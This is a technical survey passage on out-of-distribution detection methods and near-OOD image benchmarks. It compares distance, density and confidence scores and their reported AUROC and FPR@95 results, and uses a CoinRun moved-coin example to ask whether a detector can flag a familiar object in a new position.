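Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that distance scores work well on far-OOD images but less well on near-OOD ones. They attribute part of the problem to a few extreme training features, which lie close to novel images and make them seem familiar. Pulling these features back towards the rest lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR@95 on their near-OOD set by 5.65%. That set was made up of nature photographs from iNaturalist, which other researchers count as far-OOD, so "near" and "far" results from different papers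 are not always comparable.

A newer score combines features with uncertainty about the label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) measure how far an input's features would have to move for the classifier to choose each of the other classes. They treat a short average distance as a sign of novelty, after adjusting for the input's distance from the training average. On CIFAR-100, one version reached an average AUROC of 0.9705 over four novel datasets. But on CIFAR-10 the same version reached 0.9126, below the 0.9316 of an older method that only approximates the distance to the boundary.

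### A moved coin measured in pixels

The plainest distance compares two images pixel by pixel. Take a 64 by 64 image with three colour channels, each running from 0 to 1. Assume that a coin covers 4 by 4 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.5 in each channel. Moving it changes the 16 pixels it leaves and the 16 it reaches. Assume also that the background covers 2,500 of the 4,096 pixels and that a new backdrop changes each channel by 0.3. The Euclidean distances from the original image are then

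$$d_{\text{coin}}=\sqrt{32\times3\times0.5^2}\approx4.9,\qquad d_{\text{background}}=\sqrt{2500\times3\times0.3^2}\approx26.0$$

The harmless change produces a distance more than five times as large, mainly because the distance adds up over pixels and the background has far more of them than the coin. A faint background tint of 0.057 per channel, about 14 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, would produce the same distance as moving the coin.

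Ordinary variation can also make the moved coin hard to detect. Moving an 8-by-8-pixel obstacle with the same contrast, as any new level might, gives a distance of 9.8, twice that of the moved coin. A threshold low enough to detect the coin would therefore flag many ordinary levels. Scoring by the largest change in any single pixel would rank the coin (0.5) above the background (0.3), but it would give the obstacle the same score as the coin.

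As noted earlier, no method can learn detection for every pair of familiar and novel distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this limit holds even when the two distributions never overlap. Detection becomes learnable if the two are at least some fixed distance apart, or if either has a smooth enough density. In the pixel example, the moved-coin image is only 4.9 from a familiar one. To rely on this gap, a detector would need enough training images that nearly every ordinary level lay within 4.9 of one, but moving a single obstacle already changes an image by more than that.

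Mahalanobis distance can reduce the effect of the background if backgrounds varied in training. If the background was always the same, the distance amplifies a change in it, because the training variance in that direction is close to zero. Using the agent's own features might also help, since a network that plays well against any background may have features that hardly change with it. But if an agent ignores coins, its features may also hardly change when the coin moves, and then no score computed from those features could detect the move.

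### A learned sphere

Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), a method that researchers have since tried on CoinRun, does not borrow features from a classifier. In Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, the researchers train a network $\phi$ for the detection task itself, without class labels. Training moves the network's outputs for all $n$ training inputs towards a fixed centre $c$:

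$$\min_{W}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2$$

Here $W$ stands for the network's weights, and the second term penalizes large ones in each layer $\ell$. The score is the squared distance from the centre:

$$s_{\text{SVDD}}(x)=\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$$

A second version also learns a radius $R$:

$$\min_{R,W}\;R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2-R^2\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2$$

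The first term shrinks the sphere, and the second penalizes training points that fall outside it. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls what share of the training points may fall outside. Subtracting $R^2$ from the score gives a value that is positive outside the sphere and negative inside.

The network could fit the training data perfectly by sending every input to the centre, but it would then detect nothing. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse". They avoid it by fixing the centre at the average output of the untrained network and removing bias terms, the constants that layers normally add to their outputs.

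A subtler version of the problem affects the moved coin, because the gap between coin and wall in the four-square corridor was always zero during training. A network whose output depends on that gap can fit the training levels exactly as well as one whose output doesn't, but only the first would flag a coin separated from the wall. The penalty on large weights, if anything, favours the second. The same is true of a backdrop that never changed in training, so the method might end up sensitive to the coin's position, the backdrop, both or neither.

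### Improbable inputs

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags improbable ones:

$$s_{\text{density}}(x)=-\log p(x)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that $p(x)$ alone does not give the probability that $x$ came from some other distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and the numerator is unknown.

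They illustrate the difference with familiar numbers drawn from a Gaussian centred at 0 and novel numbers from a Gaussian centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model scores each number by its distance from 0. Its AUROC is 0.855, because it gives −2 the same score as 2. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives higher scores to numbers further to the right, and its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible for these two distributions.

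Real models behave similarly. Li and colleagues trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. As the models fitted the faces better, they eventually became worse at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. A large image generator trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately although it had never trained on them.

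Density also depends on details that may not matter. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but there are 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the model learns how often each breed appears, dogs will look much more novel than cats, because each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed. Someone who only wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats would need a coarser description, such as species.

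Another approach is to test whether an input is typical, since the point of highest density can be unusual. If we draw 100 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, the length of the resulting vector is usually close to 10. A vector of 100 zeros has the highest density but a length of 0, so it looks highly atypical when judged by length, even though its average of 0 is typical. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality also requires someone to choose which properties count.

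### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues extend this criticism to classifier-based scores. Training a classifier encourages it to learn features that separate its training classes from each other, but not features that would separate those classes from everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

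To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and novel features. No ordinary detector has such examples. The team tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K (two convolutional networks and two vision transformers) on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from novel images on the harder sets. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, to indistinguishable features and call it irreducible. This figure is an estimate, because scores such as Mahalanobis distance are not linear and a more flexible oracle might do better.

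The features may also contain the relevant information mixed with much that is irrelevant. The researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to familiar and novel features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC for Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

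However, the best directions for one novel dataset did not work for others. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but significantly worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who has examples of moved coins could choose directions that reveal them, but this could worsen detection of other kinds of novelty.

Uncertainty scores have the same problem when features overlap, because the logits are calculated from the features. They can also be misleading when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits and the prediction is uncertain. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 models and three novel datasets, the average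 FPR@95 of the maximum softmax probability was 66.5%. The problem also occurs with text. A language model with 96.3% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from a different dataset of the same kind.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) formalises part of this argument, assuming that familiar and novel features have different averages but the same covariance $\Sigma$. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends only on how far apart the two averages are after rescaling by $\Sigma$, not on the direction between them. Suppose one feature tracks the gap between coin and wall and another the colour of the backdrop, and both have the same variance in training. Changing either by the same amount gives the same AUROC, regardless of which one matters to the designer.

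Balachandran tested detectors on text, documents and images in 19 settings. A classifier trained with labelled novel examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors trained without them usually did worse. The gap was close to zero on an easy far-OOD test and mostly 0.02 to 0.10 on near-OOD tests. It was largest, at 0.29, for posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware. The information needed to recognise novel examples is therefore often available, and detectors trained without such examples often capture most of it, but they can miss much of it in hard cases.

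Some poor results come from faulty tests. In a benchmark of scanned documents, the model had been trained on the class that was supposed to be novel, and the AUROC was 0.326. It rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed that class from the training data. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no such fault. This fault also cannot explain the cat and dog result, because the network had never trained on dogs.

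### Outlier exposure and other remedies

One response is to give the classifier some outliers during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

The first term rewards correct labels on familiar images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards an even split $u$ between all the classes on images from an outlier set. In the CIFAR-10 tests of the energy score, Liu and colleagues lowered the average FPR@95 from 51.04% to 8.53% by fine-tuning with outliers in this way, and to 3.32% with an energy-based version. Accuracy on familiar images stayed about the same.

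Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the normal way and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But the network trained with it was over 10% less accurate under covariate shift, which they tested with other photographs of the same classes and with images altered by noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Training a model to have low confidence on a wide range of unfamiliar images can evidently also lower its confidence on images it should handle.

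For a game-playing agent, the outlier set could include levels with moved coins. But a designer who has such levels can also train the agent on them with the correct reward, and in CoinRun this training made the failure much rarer. An outlier set full of odd backdrops might make the agent hesitate in levels it would otherwise have played well.

Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognized bottles and cans as novel because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably recognize hamsters and mice as novel because they are closer to porcupines.

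Measuring uncertainty about the model itself, for example by comparing several trained networks, does not solve the problem either. This uncertainty shrinks as the model trains on more familiar data, but unfamiliar inputs are no less likely to arrive. In a small test with three classes, detection worsened as the researchers added training data.

### What broader training improves

Broad pretraining helps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on many kinds of images learn more features, including some that separate familiar classes from new ones. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score's FPR@95 was 77.8% for a standard network trained on ImageNet-1K and 46.9% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. But the larger model still had over 5% error from indistinguishable features, and the best detector fell well short of the oracle.

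Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD, with little change in ordinary accuracy, probably because they had already trained on the classes that the test treated as new. The photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K.

Better accuracy does not always bring better detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared an architecture and training images but differed in training method. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy also compress the features, which brings familiar and novel images closer together. No detector was best for every network.

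The best detection score for a network may be partly predictable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) predicted a shortlist of suitable detectors using only eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's training features cluster by class. They needed no novel data for that network, and they learned the rule on one architecture and applied it to another. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the performance gap between the strongest single detector used everywhere and the best available detector. A developer would still have to choose from the shortlist.

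Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also improved detection by applying PCA to training features alone and keeping the directions with the most variation. Li and colleagues needed novel data for their large gain, and this result partly addresses that limitation. But the filter could make the moved coin harder to detect. If a feature tracked the gap between coin and wall, it would have been constant in training, so the filter would discard it. Scores that measure what lies outside the main training directions would keep that feature, but they would also pick up any change to a backdrop that had been constant in training.

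A high AUROC does not show that a score can distinguish one kind of novelty from another. Jaziri and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them with several kinds of unfamiliar images. The detectors separated each kind well from familiar images, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily, which made the kinds much harder to tell apart. Adversarial images, which were CIFAR images with small changes calculated to cause errors, scored closer to normal than butterflies or handwritten digits did. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would therefore tend to let through adversarial images before images that merely look strange.

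## Near-OOD benchmarks: separating new classes from changed appearance

For years, researchers usually tested a detector by training a classifier on one collection of images and checking whether the detector could tell that collection's test images from another collection's. A typical test paired photographs from CIFAR-10 with pictures of house numbers. The two collections show different things, but they also differ in texture, framing and colour, so a detector can score well without responding to what the pictures show. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that two test sets used in earlier papers, LSUN-R and TIN-R, contained obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

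Wang and colleagues found signs of this shortcut inside a network they trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. They recorded its strongest activation at four successive stages. In the early stages, photographs of the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as the training classes, and differences appeared only later. Images of house numbers produced different activations from the first stage, though some of the difference faded in later stages. Early layers respond mainly to edges and textures, so a detector could identify house numbers from these features alone.

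A near-OOD benchmark is meant to keep appearance constant and change only the class. One way to do this is to split a single dataset, for instance by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as new. This is common in open-set recognition, a related field that studies how classifiers can reject classes they never trained on. But splitting a dataset leaves few classes in each part. Larger benchmarks take new classes from the source that supplied the training images, or use images chosen by hand.

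### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on the same datasets. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects, and the far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. When ImageNet-1K is the familiar data, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs.

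SSB-hard, the harder part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, contains the new classes closest in meaning to the training classes. It has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") has only 5,879 images, selected by hand to avoid accidentally including training classes.

The line between near and far is partly circular here. ImageNet-1K has so many different classes that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the novel sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed. Near-OOD scores are therefore lower by construction. It is more informative to compare how much each detector improves on the simplest one, the maximum softmax probability. These are the AUROCs for a standard network, ResNet-50, averaged over the sets in each group:

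| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ReAct caps unusually large features before computing a score, and ASH discards most of the features and computes the energy from the rest. On ImageNet, ASH gained 10.5 points over the baseline on far-OOD images (a point is 0.01 of AUROC) but only 2.2 on near-OOD images. Nearest-neighbour distance gained about 5 points on far-OOD images and lost about 5 on near-OOD ones. On the small images of CIFAR-10, though, it had the best near-OOD AUROC of any method that leaves the classifier's training unchanged, at 0.906.

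The best near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K in 2023 was 0.822, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which randomly alters the training photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on spurious features, but they did not test this directly.

### ImageNet-OOD

ImageNet-OOD, which shares no classes with ImageNet-1K, goes further in removing differences of appearance. Yang and colleagues, who built it, found two kinds of fault in earlier sets. In some sets, supposedly new classes overlapped with familiar ones. ImageNet-O includes pastry dough, although ImageNet-1K has a class for dough, and another benchmark treats "basin" as new, although many of its pictures could equally belong to the familiar class "lakeside". Other sets, including NINCO and OpenImage-O, had fewer such overlaps but drew on different sources from ImageNet, so detectors might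 exploit small differences in how the images were collected.

The team therefore took every candidate from ImageNet-21K, whose images came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K's. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all broader and narrower classes in the label hierarchy. "Frozen dessert" was removed because it may show ice cream, a familiar class. They also removed every living thing, because the hierarchy mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore", for example, contains photographs of cattle but has no link to the cattle class. After choosing the final classes by eye, they spent another six hours removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images from 637 classes, such as fried eggs and capacitors. The exclusions make the labels more reliable, but ImageNet-OOD cannot test how detectors handle an unfamiliar animal as a result.

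Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs. The first two columns measure how well the detectors separate ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs from images of new classes. In the third, sketches of ImageNet-1K classes replace the photographs. The last column uses the same images as the second but measures how well the detectors pick out the classifier's errors.

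| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | Errors, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 | 0.831 |
| Largest cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.848 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 | 0.810 |
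| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.369 | 0.657 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

(The largest cosine measures how closely the direction of the features matches that of any class's weights, ignoring their size. ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main training directions.)

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beat it by as much as one point. ViM's advantage disappeared, and ASH fell slightly behind. Much of the apparent progress on OpenImage-O may therefore have come from detecting differences in appearance.

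The sketches support this reading. A detector that responds to new classes should score a photograph of a new object as more novel than a drawing of a familiar one, but all nine detectors did so less than half the time. Nearest-neighbour distance ranked the sketch as more novel in about 74% of pairs. All nine also ranked the new object as more novel less than half the time when the familiar images were paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions from ImageNet-R. The maximum softmax probability did best in both tests but was still slightly worse than chance. *ΔEnergy* (2025) uses a similar test for vision-language models, comparing restyled pictures of known classes with pictures of new classes.

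Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, even when the images were at similar distances from ImageNet-1K. Yang and colleagues compared images at similar distances because a sketch may be further from the training photographs than a photograph of a capacitor is, which could have explained the difference. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on a separate collection.

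Zooming in on a single photograph can also make it score as much less familiar. The team started with a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier recognized with nearly 100% confidence. It scored as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images under each of maximum softmax probability, energy, ViM and ReAct. After the team zoomed in, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, and the photograph still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images under maximum softmax probability. That share fell to 83.7% with energy, 61.6% with ViM and 61.4% with ReAct. This single example doesn't show how common such drops are.

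Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar data, so a detector that uses it should do no better or worse than guessing. But the detectors confidently flagged blurred photographs as novel and rated noisy ones as familiar. They also tended to rate artistic renditions as familiar. These scores must reflect simple image statistics, since the networks had learned nothing. On ImageNet-OOD the detectors scored close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing, which suggests that its images have no obvious low-level difference from those in ImageNet-1K.

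### Detecting errors instead of new classes

The last column of the ImageNet-OOD table shows failure detection, where every photograph of a new class counts as an error, as does any photograph of a familiar class that the classifier mislabels. The maximum softmax probability did best in this test and in the team's four other failure-detection tests.

On the same images, the largest logit beat the other detector by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost to it by 2.8 points at detecting errors. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to photographs of familiar classes that the classifier had mislabelled. Both detectors ranked new classes almost identically, but the largest logit rated the mislabelled photographs as more familiar. That raises its score when the task is to accept every familiar class, but lowers it when the task is to catch mistakes. The largest logit would therefore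 be the worse choice for someone who wants a warning before a classifier fails, despite its better new-class score.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that also takes the classifier's answer into account. Their outlier-aware accuracy gives credit for accepting an image that the classifier labels correctly and for flagging one that it would get wrong:

$$\text{OAA}=\frac{n_{\text{accepted, right}}+n_{\text{flagged, wrong}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

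Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 test images right. If the detector accepts 60 of those 70 and flags 20 of the other 30, the outlier-aware accuracy is 0.80. Flagging a sketch that the classifier labels correctly lowers the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the measure over many thresholds for a normally trained network and got 0.661 with the maximum softmax probability, 0.658 with the largest logit and 0.655 with energy.

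### Grading the shift by degree

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces IS-OOD, a benchmark that gives each image one of eight levels of semantic shift and one of eight levels of covariate shift, rather than classing it as either familiar or novel. That two-way split is a poor fit for labels such as "African bush elephant", which differs from "African elephant" but makes little sense as a new class.

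To measure the two separately, the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs have similar features. They wrote captions that varied either the object or the style, such as a photo or a sketch of the same thing. From these captions they learned a rotation of CLIP's features that makes one half depend mainly on the object and the other half mainly on the style. Images and captions share a feature space, so the same rotation works on photographs. Classifying ImageNet-1K photographs from the object half alone gave 67.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% from the full features. The style half gave 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the separation is imperfect.

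In each half, an image's level of shift depends on its distance from its tenth-nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. The researchers graded about 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images this way and tested eight detectors. For most detectors, AUROC rose nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. Covariate shift had a smaller effect and usually lowered AUROC. With nearest-neighbour distance as the detector, AUROC rose about 6.6 points per semantic level and fell about 2.2 points per covariate level.

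These results seem to contradict ImageNet-OOD, where detectors responded more to style than to new classes, but ImageNet-21K contains few drastic changes of style. The researchers therefore generated a second set of images, Syn-IS, in 51 styles such as stained glass, pixel art and papercut. For most detectors, AUROC on these images rose with covariate shift. For Mahalanobis distance, it rose by 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level. Apparently, a modest change of style can hide the features that identify a new class, while a drastic one is enough to make an image look novel by itself. IS-OOD also counts every graded image as novel, so flagging a strange style improves a detector's score, whereas the sketch comparison in ImageNet-OOD penalizes it.

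### Open-set recognition and outlier exposure

Wang and colleagues tested methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition on each other's benchmarks. Methods that did well on one set of benchmarks usually did well on the other. On small images, the best training method was outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers. It raised the average AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.934 to 0.986 on OOD detection and from 0.889 to 0.932 on open-set recognition.

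The advantage did not persist at larger scale. With the largest logit as the score, a normally trained network reached an AUROC of 0.751 on the hard new classes for ImageNet. Outlier exposure gave 0.756 with outliers from Places, a collection of scenes, and 0.726 with outliers from a large set of web photographs. On the hard classes of a benchmark of similar bird species, the normal network reached 0.793, and outlier exposure with the same two outlier sets lowered this to 0.738 and 0.703.

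The explanation seems to be that the outliers in the small tests resembled the test images. For a novel test image, Wang and colleagues usually found the most similar training images among the outliers in the small tests, but not consistently in the large ones. OpenOOD v1.5 has a similar pattern. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score, 0.883, but its outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. On far-OOD images, it did worse than several methods that use no outliers.

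Unlike *COOkeD*, Wang and colleagues want detectors to find covariate shift as well, since a car's vision system may work less well at night even if every object is familiar. On the normally trained ImageNet network, the largest logit detected artistic renditions of familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.751 for the hard new classes. The higher AUROC for renditions would be a problem for a developer who wants alarms only for new classes, but might be welcome to one who expects the classifier to fail on paintings.

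### Near-OOD scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors often use vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names, without training on labelled photographs. The detector MCM applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the highest probability as its score. NegLabel adds thousands of words that are unlike the class names and checks whether the image matches those better. *COOkeD* combines three classifiers: CLIP, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features, and an ordinary network trained on the familiar images. It averages their probabilities and uses the entropy of the result as its score.

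*COOkeD* reports these AUROCs for ImageNet-1K, with the same near-OOD and far-OOD sets as OpenOOD v1.5:

| Detector | Model | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.689 | 0.913 |
| NegLabel | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.732 | 0.947 |
| MCM | CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 0.733 | 0.915 |
| NegLabel | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.779 | 0.948 |
| *COOkeD* | CLIP ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50 | 0.817 | 0.952 |
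| SCALE | ResNet-50 | 0.814 | 0.965 |
| CombOOD | ResNet-50 | 0.952 | 0.902 |

The last two rows come from the OpenOOD leaderboard. CombOOD's near-OOD score is far above the others and higher than its own far-OOD score, even though the near-OOD sets had been harder for detectors. *COOkeD* left CombOOD out of its wider comparison because of implementation problems. None of the other near-OOD scores exceeds the 0.822 that ASH reached with AugMix in 2023. Large pretrained models improved far-OOD detection more clearly than near-OOD detection.

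The number of familiar classes also affects the score. On the same near-OOD images, MCM with the smaller CLIP model scored 0.846 when the familiar data were 200 ImageNet classes and 0.689 when they were all 1,000. This makes it hard to compare these scores with those in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), whose near-OOD test uses subsets called ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. In that test, the paper's detector, which uses a multimodal language model, beats the energy score.

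Some recent papers still use the older test sets. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.948 for NegLabel on iNaturalist, Textures and the scene collections SUN and Places. In *COOkeD*, with a CLIP model of the same size, NegLabel's near-OOD score was 0.779. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found that the four older sets overlap visually with ImageNet and that at least one image appears in both Places and ImageNet. On a simple similarity measure, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly novel images passed a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. This does not mean that most of them are mislabelled, but the boundary between familiar and novel images is less clear than a score of 0.948 might suggest.

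Near-OOD detection on small images has improved more. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used features from DINOv3, a large image model, without fine-tuning it or using class labels. They trained a small second model to measure how typical an image's features are of the familiar set. With CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as novel, the AUROC was 0.943, about the same as earlier networks achieved after fine-tuning with labels. They shrank images from all their small-image datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged them, so that differences in resolution would not reveal which images were novel. They also found that the choice of detector mattered less as the pretrained models grew, and that plain Mahalanobis distance came to perform nearly as well as their more complex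 method.

The training data for DINOv3 and CLIP probably contains pictures of most everyday objects, including many that these tests treat as new. The models' scores are therefore weaker evidence of how well they detect objects absent from their training data.

A good average also does not guarantee good results on another dataset. De la Jara and colleagues tried seven detectors on 17 familiar datasets, including birds, food, satellite images and drawings. Every detector missed at least 89% of the novel images (FPR@95) on its worst dataset. NegLabel's miss rate was about 13 percentage points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits.

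De la Jara and colleagues explain many of these reversals by separating how well an image matches its best class name (the "level") from how far that match stands out from the others (the "sharpness"). Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three names, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The first has a higher level, but both have the same sharpness, so MCM gives them the same score. Sharpness was more useful on ImageNet, where MCM missed 60.0% of novel images and the largest similarity missed 72.7%. Level was more useful on bird species, where MCM missed about 23% and the largest similarity missed about 2%.

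To fix this, they compute the original score, the level and the sharpness, and flag an image if any of them is unusually low for familiar data. This lowered MCM's average miss rate over five tasks, which combine near-OOD and far-OOD images, from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised it to 54.1%, so the improvement did not come merely from adding more scores.

### A familiar object in a new place

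None of these benchmarks includes a case like the moved coin, because SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD define novelty by an object's class, not its position. Grading the shift as IS-OOD does would not obviously help. Its captions vary the object and the style but not the object's position, and CLIP was not designed to measure whether position matters to an agent.

The closest is Waterbirds, one of Wang and colleagues' tests of covariate shift, which places photographs of familiar birds against new backgrounds. For a classifier trained on bird species, the largest logit detected these images with an AUROC of 0.819 on the easier part of the test and 0.752 on the harder part. But changing the background doesn't change the correct species label, whereas in CoinRun the right move depends on where the coin is.

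The failure-detection test with ImageNet-OOD counts only wrong labels on individual photographs, whereas an agent can make many reasonable-looking moves before it passes the coin. A comparable benchmark for agents would need pairs of levels that differ only in the coin's position and pairs that differ only in the backdrop.

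## False alarms on harmless novelty

Setting a threshold so that a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs limits false alarms only on familiar inputs. The false alarm rate on harmless novelty depends on the scores those novel inputs get, which the developer doesn't have when choosing the threshold. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at about 1.64. If a new backdrop raises every score by 1, the detector flags 26% of the inputs with that backdrop. It flags 64% if the rise is 2 and 91% if the rise is 3, while the rate on familiar inputs stays at 5%. Some detectors for robots come with guaranteed limits on false alarms, but a limit derived from familiar data doesn't cover harmless novelty either.

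Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who built ImageNet-OOD, found that all seven detectors they examined rejected significantly more correctly labelled images when the images were corrupted or restyled.

### Full-spectrum detection

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) designed tests that penalize false alarms on harmless novelty. Earlier tests mostly left out restyled images of known classes or counted them as novel. Full-spectrum detection counts them as familiar, so a detector has to accept known classes in any style and flag only new classes.

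In their digit benchmark, a small network trains on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The familiar test images are 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from another handwritten collection and 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The near-OOD images show letters and clothing in a style close to MNIST's. These are AUROCs with and without the restyled digits on the familiar side:

| Detector | Letters, MNIST only | Letters, all digits | Clothing, MNIST only | Clothing, all digits |
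|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.888 | 0.325 | 0.994 | 0.397 |
| ODIN | 0.899 | 0.290 | 0.997 | 0.385 |
| SEM | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.950 | 0.802 |

ODIN softens the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it. SEM is the team's own method. Energy and Mahalanobis distance both scored at least 0.88 on letters but fell to 0.255 and 0.791, respectively.

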